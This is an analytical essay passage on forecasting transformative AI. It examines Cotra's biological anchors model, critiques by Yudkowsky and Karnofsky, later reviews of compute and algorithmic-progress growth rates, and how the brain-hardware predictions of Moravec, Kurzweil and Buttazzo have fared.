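These are costs for someone using the methods of 2020. At the prices of 2020, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so a training run of 10^33 FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to close the gap:

- The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years.
- Algorithmic progress would halve the computation needed every two to three years.
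- Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of about 1% of GDP.

Multiplying the three gives the largest affordable run, measured in 2020's FLOP. By 2040, for example, spending would have reached about $180 billion, and both the price and the computation needed would have halved eight times:

$$\underbrace{1.8\times10^{11}}_{\text{dollars}}\times\underbrace{10^{17}\times2^{8}}_{\text{FLOP per dollar}}\times\underbrace{2^{8}}_{\text{better methods}}\approx10^{33}$$

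That is just enough for the medium-horizon anchor. The full model uses a wide range of possible compute requirements for each anchor, and its overall median is twelve years later.

After 2025, these assumptions make the affordable training run grow about 2.5-fold a year, so a thousandfold difference between two anchors shifts the date by only seven and a half years. Four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, even though the estimates of training compute differed by a factor of 10^17. Alexander wondered whether this agreement reflected something real, but most of it arises because the dates depend on the logarithm of the compute required. Four of the anchors lie between 10^30 and 10^36 FLOP, so at 2.5-fold a year their dates can't be more than about fifteen years apart.

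He also tested the model by changing many inputs at once, and the median moved only to about 2065. This is limited evidence that the forecast is robust, because the changes partly cancelled. He assumed faster algorithmic progress, which brings the date forward, but also lower spending and a slower fall in prices, which push it back.

*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) moves Cotra's forecast earlier, giving a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She had lowered the bar for what counts as transformative, become more optimistic about training with short horizons, and seen AI improve faster than she expected. The first two changes reduce the amount of training needed but don't change the growth rate.

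### A lifetime of computation

The lifetime anchor is the easiest to test, because AI developers have already passed it:

$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s}\times10^{9}\ \text{seconds}=10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

A billion seconds is about 32 years. Counting only the first eighteen would lower the total to about 6×10^23.

Training GPT-3 took 3×10^23 FLOP, about a third of the 10^24 FLOP anchor. Estimates put GPT-4 at about 2×10^25, or 20 times the anchor, and Grok 4 at about 5×10^26, or 500 times. Neither GPT-4 nor Grok 4 could do every cognitive task that a person can. Alexander had predicted this in 2022, arguing that if 10^24 FLOP were enough, OpenAI should have stumbled on human-level AI while working on prototypes of GPT-4.

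An error in the estimate of the brain's computing speed probably isn't the explanation. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s implies a lifetime total of 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4's training used five times the upper figure. For the lifetime anchor to exceed Grok 4's training compute, the brain would have to perform more than 5×10^17 FLOP/s.

So a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough for developers using the methods of 2023 or 2025, but it could be enough with better methods. If Carlsmith is right, every adult reached human-level ability on about 10^24 FLOP. But a baby starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and it learns in a way nobody has managed to copy. We can't tell from the anchor how long it will take to find equivalents for that starting point and way of learning, which is a good reason to give it a weight of only 5%, as Cotra does.

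### Twenty watts

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks all the anchors are equally useless for predicting a date. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) presents his case through imaginary conversations with Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others.

Yudkowsky's best-known argument against predicting AI from the brain's computation is an analogy with electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because we know that brains and chips use energy in completely different ways. Yudkowsky says they will also use computation in completely different ways, and that comparing them by computation only looks more reasonable because we don't know the details.

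Yudkowsky argues that the date of human-level machine intelligence depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they would need at each level of knowledge. He says only the available computing power has a graph we can extend. He compares a forecaster who relies on that graph to someone who searches for lost keys under a streetlight because it is easier to see there.

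He does think the brain's figure overstates what a machine would need. Neurons are so slow that anything a brain does on the time scale of perception takes at most about a hundred steps in sequence, whereas a chip can carry out billions each second. A fast sequential machine can simulate a slow parallel one without doing more operations in total, but the reverse is often impossible. Some tasks should therefore take a chip far fewer operations than a brain. This is a sound reason to expect that human-level AI could need less than R, though it doesn't show how much less. Current neural networks also gain little from a chip's sequential speed, since most of their arithmetic is parallel too.

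The comparison with electricity goes too far. Experiments have shown that networks improve in a fairly regular way as developers train them with more computation, and Cotra used experiments of this kind to estimate how much computation training would take. She used the brain only to decide how large the network should be. Yudkowsky's objection is much stronger against that step than against the rest of her calculation.

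Yudkowsky also had a more practical test. If the computation needed for a task halves every two to three years, methods became about 50 times as efficient between 2006 and 2021. Someone using the methods of 2006 with 50 times the computing power used in 2021 should be able to reproduce anything AI could do in 2021. He found this unbelievable, because researchers in 2006 were only just learning to train networks with several layers.

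His general point that methods would change has held up better than his view of which ones would matter. He expected GPT-3's design to level off not far beyond GPT-3's ability, however much developers enlarged it. The basic design has gone much further than that, although developers have also added other kinds of training, so his prediction hasn't been tested exactly. He also gave networks made of many small experts as an example of a technique that could change how training uses computation. He said he didn't expect the technique to lead anywhere, but Kimi K2 uses it.

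### A bound instead of a date

Holden Karnofsky, then a head of Open Philanthropy, answered that Yudkowsky had misread the report. Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* quotes Cotra's argument that by the time one expensive route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody will plausibly have taken it or found a cheaper one. A new method would then bring AI earlier than her estimate, so the estimate is a soft upper bound. Cotra settled on treating it as a rough central estimate, though. She expected her model to be too optimistic about the next few years, because data and testing take time to arrange even when the computation is affordable, and too pessimistic about the distant future.

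In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky uses biological anchors to set limits on what someone could reasonably believe, and gives the probabilities below.

| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he finds defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About two thirds | One third to 90% |

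These ranges rule out very little, but they were enough for his argument against people who thought transformative AI was nowhere close and not worth thinking about. He admits that the report treats computing power as the only serious obstacle and assumes a brute-force kind of training that he doesn't expect anyone to use. If someone has other reasons to expect AI sooner, he says, Bio Anchors gives them no reason to change their mind.

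Karnofsky also thought Yudkowsky was too hard on the earlier forecasters. Yudkowsky had cited Platt's law, a half-joking rule that forecasters always put human-level AI thirty years away, and Cotra's 2020 report fits the rule almost exactly. Karnofsky replied that the record of past forecasts fits it only loosely. He added that if transformative AI arrives in the next few decades, Moravec's 1988 forecast of about 2010 will look impressive compared with the common view at the time that it wasn't coming at all.

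The main disagreement is over whether the expensive route would produce human-level intelligence. If it wouldn't, its cost is not an upper bound. Yudkowsky thought that a brain-sized network trained with current methods would probably fail, while Karnofsky thought that something fairly close to it would probably succeed. Neither had much evidence for his view in 2021.

*Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) gives a biological argument for the upper bound. Like Kurzweil, it starts from the small size of the genome, but it concludes that evolution can't have tuned every connection, so a smaller network might do as well. It estimates that 2×10^12 to 2×10^16 parameters should be enough for any task a person can do in a second. Kimi K2 and DeepSeekMath-V2 both have fewer parameters than the low end of that range, and their abilities are at least consistent with such a bound.

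*A concern about the evolutionary anchor* questions whether the evolution anchor is a bound at all, though it seems the safest one because evolution did produce human intelligence. The anchor counts only the computation inside animals' brains, but anyone who repeated evolution on a computer would also have to simulate food, predators and weather, or a simpler environment that did the same job. Cotra thought the brains would likely account for most of the computation, but she was not confident.

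Another critic, the pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist, argued that the model depends almost entirely on the assumption that Moore's law continues. If it does, every anchor eventually becomes affordable, even repeating evolution, so the biology hardly matters.

How true this is depends on the anchor. In the years just after 2025, falling hardware prices account for about 31% of the growth in Cotra's model (on a log scale), better methods for another 31%, and higher spending for 38%. Once spending reaches its limit and can grow only as fast as the economy, falling prices account for nearly half. So the long-horizon and evolution anchors depend heavily on decades of cheaper hardware, but a rich company can reach the nearer ones partly by spending more.

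### The growth rate was too low

Five years later, forecasters compared Cotra's assumptions with data, using effective compute as the measure. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better methods. If methods have become ten times as efficient, a run of 10^26 FLOP has an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP.

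In a review from February 2026, Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he reports that effective compute grew about 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra had expected 3.6-fold. He puts the distance from the AI of 2020 to human-level AI at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. The time needed to cover it is

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10}3.6}=21.6\ \text{years}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{12}{\log_{10}10.7}=11.7\ \text{years}$$

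Alexander took the comparison from John Crox, who in 2025 checked a related forecast by Tom Davidson. Davidson's 2023 model extends Cotra's by letting AI systems speed up AI research. But the totals in Crox's post, *Takeoff speeds update*, differ from Alexander's. Crox wrote that effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year, compared with the growth of about 2.5-fold assumed in the original model.

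Alexander also uses 3.6 for both the growth in effective compute that Cotra expected and the growth in physical computation that Epoch AI measured. The measured figure is sound, since it matches the product of Epoch's separate trends for chip speed, number of chips and length of training. The figure for Cotra's expectation is more doubtful, because her assumptions for the years after 2025 multiply to 2.5, the same as Crox's figure for Davidson. The 3.6 may include the faster rise in spending that she expected before 2025.

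| Growth in effective compute | Rate per year | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude | Date, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed, according to Crox | 2.5 times | 30.2 | 2050 |
| Assumed, according to Alexander | 3.6 times | 21.6 | 2041 |
| Measured, according to Alexander | 10.7 times | 11.7 | 2031 |
| Measured, according to Crox | 12 times | 11.1 | 2031 |

The slowest rate gives the date closest to the report's median of 2052, which is another reason to prefer 2.5 over 3.6 as a summary of Cotra's assumptions.

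The choice affects how much of the error came from algorithmic progress. Alexander says methods became three times as efficient each year, whereas Cotra had assumed a 30% gain. This mistake explains about three quarters of the shortfall if she expected 3.6-fold growth in total, and a little over half if she expected 2.5-fold growth. In the second case, the rest comes from physical computation growing faster than she thought. Her forecast of spending was fairly good. She expected a billion-dollar training run by 2025, and a comment under Crox's post cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, cost about $400 million to train.

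Crox got a date of 2030 by making two changes to Davidson's model, although Alexander attributes the date only to Epoch's numbers. The new growth rates alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Cutting the effective compute needed for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2×10^32 had a slightly larger effect, moving the date from 2040 to 2032 by itself. With both changes, the model gave late 2028, and Crox's average over several scenarios was 2030.

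Crox based his lower requirement on the performance of existing AI rather than on the brain. He estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and used Davidson's estimate that going from 1% to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. He admits that the 2.5% is hard to support with data. Other successors to Bio Anchors also extrapolate hardware trends but use existing AI instead of the brain to set the requirement. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* keeps Cotra's trends in spending, hardware and methods, but derives the requirement from how language models improve with scale. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses measurements of the length of programming tasks that AI systems can complete.

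They also depend on computation continuing to grow, which would soon become very expensive. If physical computation grew 3.6-fold a year from GPT-3 until effective compute had risen by twelve orders of magnitude, the last training run would use about 9×10^29 FLOP. Even if the price of computation halved every two years from its 2020 level, that run would cost about $160 billion in 2032. Crox slowed the growth of computation in his scenarios from 2025 because he thought companies would each spend hundreds of billions of dollars only if they could see that human-level AI was very close.

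The reviews show that some of Cotra's inputs were wrong, but not yet that 2052 is wrong, because the dates around 2030 that Alexander and Crox prefer are also forecasts. Alexander points out that her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those forecasters now favour. The AI researcher Marius Hobbhahn had warned that the model was overconfident because it treated the rate of algorithmic progress and the fall in hardware prices as single fixed numbers. A range for each would have given more probability to both early and late dates.

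### How fast methods improve

Cotra had said that she had studied algorithmic progress less than any other part of her model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition networks released between 2012 and 2019 until each matched AlexNet, a network from 2012. The newest needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months. Hernandez and Brown also noted that the time programs took to solve a standard set of planning problems had halved every 13 months over two decades.

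She then chose a slower rate than either. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on improving performance on a narrow test with clear answers, but nobody could yet do that for transformative AI. The argument was sensible, but she seems to have adjusted the rate in the wrong direction. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and Alexander's explanation is that methods improve more slowly on an easy task, where researchers have already found the obvious ways to reduce computation, than on a hard one, where many remain.

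A threefold gain each year compounds to about 14 million-fold over the fifteen years in Yudkowsky's test, compared with 50-fold at Cotra's rate. This makes his point about the methods of 2006 look much stronger, but it also means a forecaster can accept the point and still use a fixed rate.

Recent estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that the computation needed to match an earlier model's ability falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. The result is sensitive to a few models. In the discussion below the post, removing two of them lowers one estimate from about 58-fold to about 44-fold, probably because one of the two was Grok 3. The data also leave out companies that don't publish their training compute.

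*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* doubts that there is a steady exponential trend to measure. It argues that many savings come from adapting a program to particular hardware or a particular model size, and that each of these savings is limited. It counts gains from better training data separately, including those from distillation, in which developers train a new model on an older model's answers. Distillation can make catching up very cheap, but it requires an older model that already has the ability, so we can't infer from a high catch-up rate how fast the best models will improve.

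The table shows what each estimate would mean if it applied to the best models. The third column assumes that physical computation grows 3.6-fold a year. The last column converts the 5×10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 in 2025 into the amount someone using 2020 methods would have needed.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude | Grok 4, in 2020's FLOP |
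|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's assumption | 1.3 times | 18 | 2×10^27 |
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | 15 | 7×10^27 |
| Epoch AI's figure, as Alexander gives it | 3 times | 12 | 10^29 |
| Catch-up, low estimate | 16 times | 7 | 5×10^32 |
| Catch-up, high estimate | 60 times | 5 | 4×10^35 |

The figures in the last column differ by more than eight orders of magnitude. At Cotra's rate, Grok 4 was about 500 times short of the short-horizon anchor. At threefold a year, it was about eight times short, and the largest training runs should pass that anchor around the end of 2026 if growth stays on trend. At the highest rate, Grok 4 had almost reached the long-horizon anchor. AI should also have covered all twelve orders of magnitude by 2025 at that rate, so either the rate doesn't apply to the best models or twelve orders of magnitude were not enough.

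## How the dated predictions have turned out

Moravec, Kurzweil, Buttazzo and Son predicted when hardware would match the brain, and most of them also predicted when machines would match people. Almost all the hardware dates have passed, with mixed results. The dates for machines matching people are all 2029 or later, so nobody can judge them yet.

| Forecast | Hardware date | Outcome | Arrival date |
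|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976 | 10^12 instructions per second for $1 million, about 1986 | Up to 18 years late | None given |
| Moravec, late 1970s | 10^12 in a supercomputer, late 1990s | On time | None given |
| Moravec, 1989 | 10^13 in a supercomputer, about 2010 | Eight years early | About 2030 or later |
| Moravec, 1989 | 10^13 in a desktop computer, 2029 | Early, counting 16-bit operations | About 2030 or later |
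| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 in a supercomputer, by 2008 | Three years early | About 2048 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 for $1,000, 2020s | On time, counting 16-bit operations | About 2048 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 and 2005 | 10^16 or 2×10^16 for $1,000, 2023 | Missed at every precision | 2029 |
| Buttazzo, 2001 | 5 million gigabytes in a personal computer, 2029 | Not due, but hopelessly behind | None given |
| Son, 2010 | 30 billion transistors on a chip, 2018 | On time | By about 2047 |

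### Memory in an ordinary computer

Buttazzo's equation predicts that a typical personal computer will have a million gigabytes of memory in 2026. Steam, an online shop for computer games, runs a large monthly survey of its customers' hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *32GB dethrones 16GB as top RAM capacity in gaming rigs* (2026), 42% of the computers in the September 2026 survey had 32 gigabytes and 38% had 16. A month later, 16 gigabytes was ahead again, and Windows Central's *Windows 10 is losing Steam gamers* (2026) attributes the swing to a change in who answered. The survey is voluntary and covers people who play games, and they probably own better machines than most office workers.

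The equation predicts 16 gigabytes of memory for late 2006 and 32 for 2008. Few personal computers had more than 4 gigabytes in 2008, so the trend had already broken when Buttazzo repeated the equation that year. For 2026, the equation predicts about 31,000 times as much memory as even a 32-gigabyte computer has.

Correcting his neuron count to 86 billion only makes the forecast look worse, because the new date has already passed:

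$$\text{year}=1966+4\log_{10}(4.3\times10^{14})=2024.5$$

The main error was in the growth rate. His line has memory doubling every 1.2 years and gives about 320 million bytes for 2000. Growth from there to 32 gigabytes in 2026 is a doubling every 3.9 years. At that slower rate, personal computers will have 5 million gigabytes in the 2090s.

Using a network of computers instead of one machine brings the date forward by about seventy years, whereas Buttazzo expected only a few. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 200,000 of them, roughly the number in Colossus 1 in early 2025, have 16 million gigabytes, three times what he said was needed. We can't say whether this made self-awareness possible because, as Buttazzo wrote, self-consciousness is an internal state that nobody can measure.

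### Moravec's supercomputers

Moravec's first predicted date was his least accurate. In 1986 the fastest commercial supercomputer, the Cray 2, ran about 10^9 instructions per second, a thousandth of the 10^12 he had expected $1 million to buy. Moravec mentions a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers at Virginia Tech that in 2004 performed over 10^13 operations per second and cost about $6 million, or about 1.7×10^12 operations per second per million dollars. His target had therefore been met by 2004, at most eighteen years late.

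His later dates were much more accurate. At the end of the 1970s he thought a supercomputer could have the necessary power in about twenty years if people put as much effort into it as the nuclear weapons laboratories did. One of those laboratories, Sandia, passed 10^12 operations per second with ASCI Red at the end of 1996. Japan's Earth Simulator passed 10^13 in 2002, and IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10^14 in 2005.

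AI was far below human level when these machines appeared. In 2004 Moravec's company was building self-navigating vehicles with computers that ran about a billion operations per second, which he compared to the brainpower of a guppy. That March, DARPA, the American military research agency, held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and the best entrant covered about seven miles of a course of roughly 140. Five vehicles finished a similar course in October 2005, but each carried only a few ordinary computers, so their success did not depend on Blue Gene. Three years later Buttazzo wrote that a computer could pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text, only on narrow topics such as chess.

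Moravec can reasonably answer that roboticists could not use the supercomputers. In his view, the date that matters is when ordinary researchers can afford the hardware. In 1998 he forecast that this would happen in the 2020s, and by 2026 $1,000 worth of AI chips could perform about 10^14 16-bit operations per second. However, an eight-core desktop processor performs only a few hundred billion of the general-purpose instructions he was counting per second, which is hundreds of times too few. His date is right only if we count the kind of arithmetic that neural networks use, though that kind turned out to matter for AI.

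### What $1,000 bought in 2023

Kurzweil predicted that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in about 2023. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he says that progress has "kept on schedule". But he has also lowered the target. A reader's review, *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), points out that the new book puts the brain at 10^14 calculations per second, a hundredth of the 2005 figure.

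The table compares both targets with the computing power that $1,000 buys, leaving out the cost of the rest of the computer. The H100 price is about $26,000, and the RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, launched at $1,599. The 2026 rows start from Epoch AI's average price at the end of 2025 and assume that it keeps improving at its current rate. The 4-bit row assumes that a chip runs 4-bit operations 12.5 times as fast as 16-bit ones, as NVIDIA's Rubin does.

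| Hardware | Number format | Operations per second for $1,000 | Compared with 10^16 | Compared with 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 2023 | 16-bit | 3.8×10^13 | 1/260 | 0.4 times |
| RTX 4090, 2023 | 32-bit | 5.2×10^13 | 1/190 | 0.5 times |
| RTX 4090, 2023 | 8-bit | 4.1×10^14 | 1/24 | 4 times |
| Average AI chip, late 2026 | 16-bit | 1.3×10^14 | 1/80 | 1.3 times |
| Average AI chip, late 2026 | 4-bit | 1.6×10^15 | 1/6 | 16 times |

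Measured against the 2005 estimate, the forecast had not come true in 2023 at any numerical precision, and it still has not in 2026. Measured against the 2024 estimate, it came true in 2023 with 8-bit numbers and two or three years late with 16-bit numbers.

Kurzweil's own data give a similar answer. He writes in his book that a dollar now buys about 1.6 trillion times as much computing as it did in 1959, when the PDP-1 computer performed 100,000 operations per second. A PDP-1 cost about $120,000, or roughly $1.2 million in 2023 money. If he measured from that machine, $1,000 bought about 1.3×10^14 operations per second in 2023. This figure may be too high, because the last two points on his chart are Google chips that customers can only rent, so someone had to convert a rental price into a purchase price.

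Live Forever Club's reading notes on the book, *The Singularity is Nearer*, record Kurzweil's claim that he argued for about 10^14 in a 1993 debate with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, so it would be unfair to say that he simply lowered his estimate after his prediction failed. But his 1992 magazine column and his 2001 essay both used 2×10^16. Even with the lower estimate of 10^14, the old formula gives 2016, which is seven to ten years too early.

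On Kurzweil's curve, price-performance should have risen about 220,000-fold from 2005 to 2023. His 2024 book reports a gain of about 11,200-fold, about a twentieth of that. It gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, longer than the one year in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. The book's chart shows a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale, which means steady exponential growth without the acceleration he predicted.

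Kurzweil's forecast for an earlier year, 2009, did better. Fourmilab's *Books by Kurzweil, Ray* lists his 1999 predictions for that year, beginning with a $1,000 personal computer that performs about a trillion calculations per second. AMD sold a $199 graphics card with that speed in 2008, counting 32-bit operations, although a personal computer's main processor was still far slower. His forecast for the next milestone looks much worse. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the 2005 book expected $1,000 to buy about 10^17 computations per second in the early 2030s, but at the current rate that will happen in about 2043.

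### How past forecasts of AI have fared

Hardware is easier to forecast than AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI, and the researchers reduced each date to a single year so they could compare them.

More than a third of the forecasters expected human-level AI 16 to 25 years after making their predictions. Experts' dates were much like those of non-experts and those of earlier forecasts that had failed. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular idea that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before the end of their own lives.

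The study couldn't measure the accuracy of forecasts whose dates were still in the future. It did show that most of the forecasts must be wrong, because they were decades apart, and that being an expert didn't seem to help. Kurzweil first gave his date of 2029 in 1999, when it was thirty years away, so it isn't a typical guess of "about twenty years". Unusually, he also hasn't changed it since.

In *The Errors, Insights and Lessons of Famous AI Predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five well-known cases in detail, including Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. They split these predictions into 172 statements, and nine volunteers rated about 42% of them true or mostly true. Kurzweil had marked himself more generously, finding 86% correct in his own review. The researchers still thought 42% was a good result for specific claims made ten years ahead. Armstrong later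 organised a similar exercise for Kurzweil's 2019 predictions, and volunteers rated only about a quarter true or mostly true.

These scores show that his accuracy fell as he predicted further ahead. They cover subjects from portable computers to education, though, so they don't directly test forecasting from brain size.

Sceptics have also made predictions that turned out wrong. Kurzweil cites the MIT researcher Tomaso Poggio, who said in October 2014 that describing the content of an image would be one of the hardest tasks for a machine and would need another cycle of basic research. Poggio thought it was at least twenty years away. The next month, Google demonstrated a system that did it.

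### Kurzweil's 2029 and the forecasts of 2026

Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 is that a machine will pass a Turing test. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 on it, under rules Kurzweil calls much harder than those of other versions of the test. Three judges each interview the machine and three people for two hours apiece. To pass, the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges must rank it as more human than at least two of the people.

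Machines have already passed easier versions of the Turing test. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges talked to GPT-4.5 and a person for five minutes and picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. The result doesn't settle the bet, because a two-hour interview gives an expert far more chances to find a weakness.

Other forecasters define the target differently, and their dates are two decades apart.

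| Forecaster | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | A machine passes a demanding Turing test | 2029 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a text-based Turing test, does well on school mathematics and a test of common sense, and learns a difficult video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a two-hour Turing test with images and sound, answers expert questions, writes programs and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
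| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the entire programming staff of a leading AI company | Around 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI does better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The Metaculus dates are from July 2026. One combines the guesses of about 1,800 users of the forecasting site, and the other about 1,900. For the AI Futures Project's forecast, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimates that the length of the programming tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to four and a half months.

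The Forecasting Research Institute published its figures in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its superforecasters are people with a strong record of predicting world events. The institute's dates assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. A median date of 2050 under that assumption means roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the central date would be later without it. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

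Part of the disagreement is therefore about definitions. If a machine wins Kurzweil his bet in 2029 but is still worse than a good lawyer or accountant, both he and the institute's experts could be right.

Kurzweil finds it encouraging that opinion has moved towards his prediction. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts expected human-level AI in about 2060, and says that by May 2022 the Metaculus forecast matched his date of 2029. But his critics changed their minds because they saw what language models could do, and most never accepted his estimate of the brain's computing power.

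### What a correct 2029 would prove

If a machine wins the bet in 2029, Kurzweil could fairly say that he had identified what was holding AI back. In 1964 Frank Rosenblatt, who had built one of the first neural networks, told him that adding more layers would overcome its limitations. Researchers could not make much use of that idea for decades because they lacked computing power and training data. According to Kurzweil, the price-performance of computing rose about 2.8 billion-fold between 1969 and 2016, and many-layered networks began to work well in the 2010s.

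The timing also fits Moravec's view that progress in AI depends on affordable hardware. AlexNet, which started the boom in 2012, trained on two gaming cards that together performed about 3×10^12 operations per second, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Neural networks therefore took off shortly before cheap hardware reached his figure, which we wouldn't expect if the figure had no connection with AI. This could still be a coincidence, because brain estimates vary so widely that cheap hardware would be near one of them in almost any decade.

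The case against giving the method credit is that its own steps don't lead to 2029. Kurzweil added about six years for software to the year when $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second. At the price-performance and growth rate that Epoch AI measured, $1,000 will buy that many 16-bit operations in about 2037, so the same reasoning gives 2043. Japan's K computer became the first machine of any price to reach 10^16 in 2011, and counting from that year would give 2017. The calculation does give 2029 with Kurzweil's own price data and the lower estimate of 10^14 for the brain, but he didn't use that estimate when he made the prediction.

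Kurzweil has also kept the 2029 date despite changes that should have moved it. *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked?* quotes his 2001 reply to Lanier, which gives 2020 for the hardware and around 2030 for the software, a delay of ten years instead of six. He later cut his brain estimate by a factor of a hundred, which at his current doubling time moves the hardware date almost nine years earlier. He also dropped the acceleration from his growth curve. These changes partly cancel, but because the forecast stayed at 2029 through all of them, it doesn't seem to depend very closely on the calculation.

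The software came from training networks on huge amounts of text, not from the brain scans Kurzweil had expected. A defender can fairly reply that he was wrong about the details but right about the main cause, which was more computing. But the claim that more computing will help is much weaker than the one he used to set a date, and it doesn't depend on neuron counts.

A single correct date is also weak evidence when many people have made forecasts. Suppose a sound method gets within two years of the truth half the time, while a random pick between 2010 and 2060 does so about one time in ten. If we had chosen Kurzweil's forecast in advance, a hit would multiply the odds that his method was sound, rather than a random guess, by five. But with dozens of published dates spread over several decades, at least one was going to be close. If we single out his forecast because it turned out to be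 right, most of that factor of five disappears.

Intermediate predictions could provide better evidence, but only if rival explanations would have predicted something different. Kurzweil says he expected AI to reach a great variety of intellectual achievements by 2020 on the way to 2029, and points to its victories at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and the board game Go. Both victories came before 2020, but almost anyone who expected AI to improve, for whatever reason, would have expected it to win games before it could pass for a person in a two-hour conversation. His prediction about how much computing power $1,000 would buy in 2023 was a more specific test of the hardware method, and it was wrong by a factor of at least 24.
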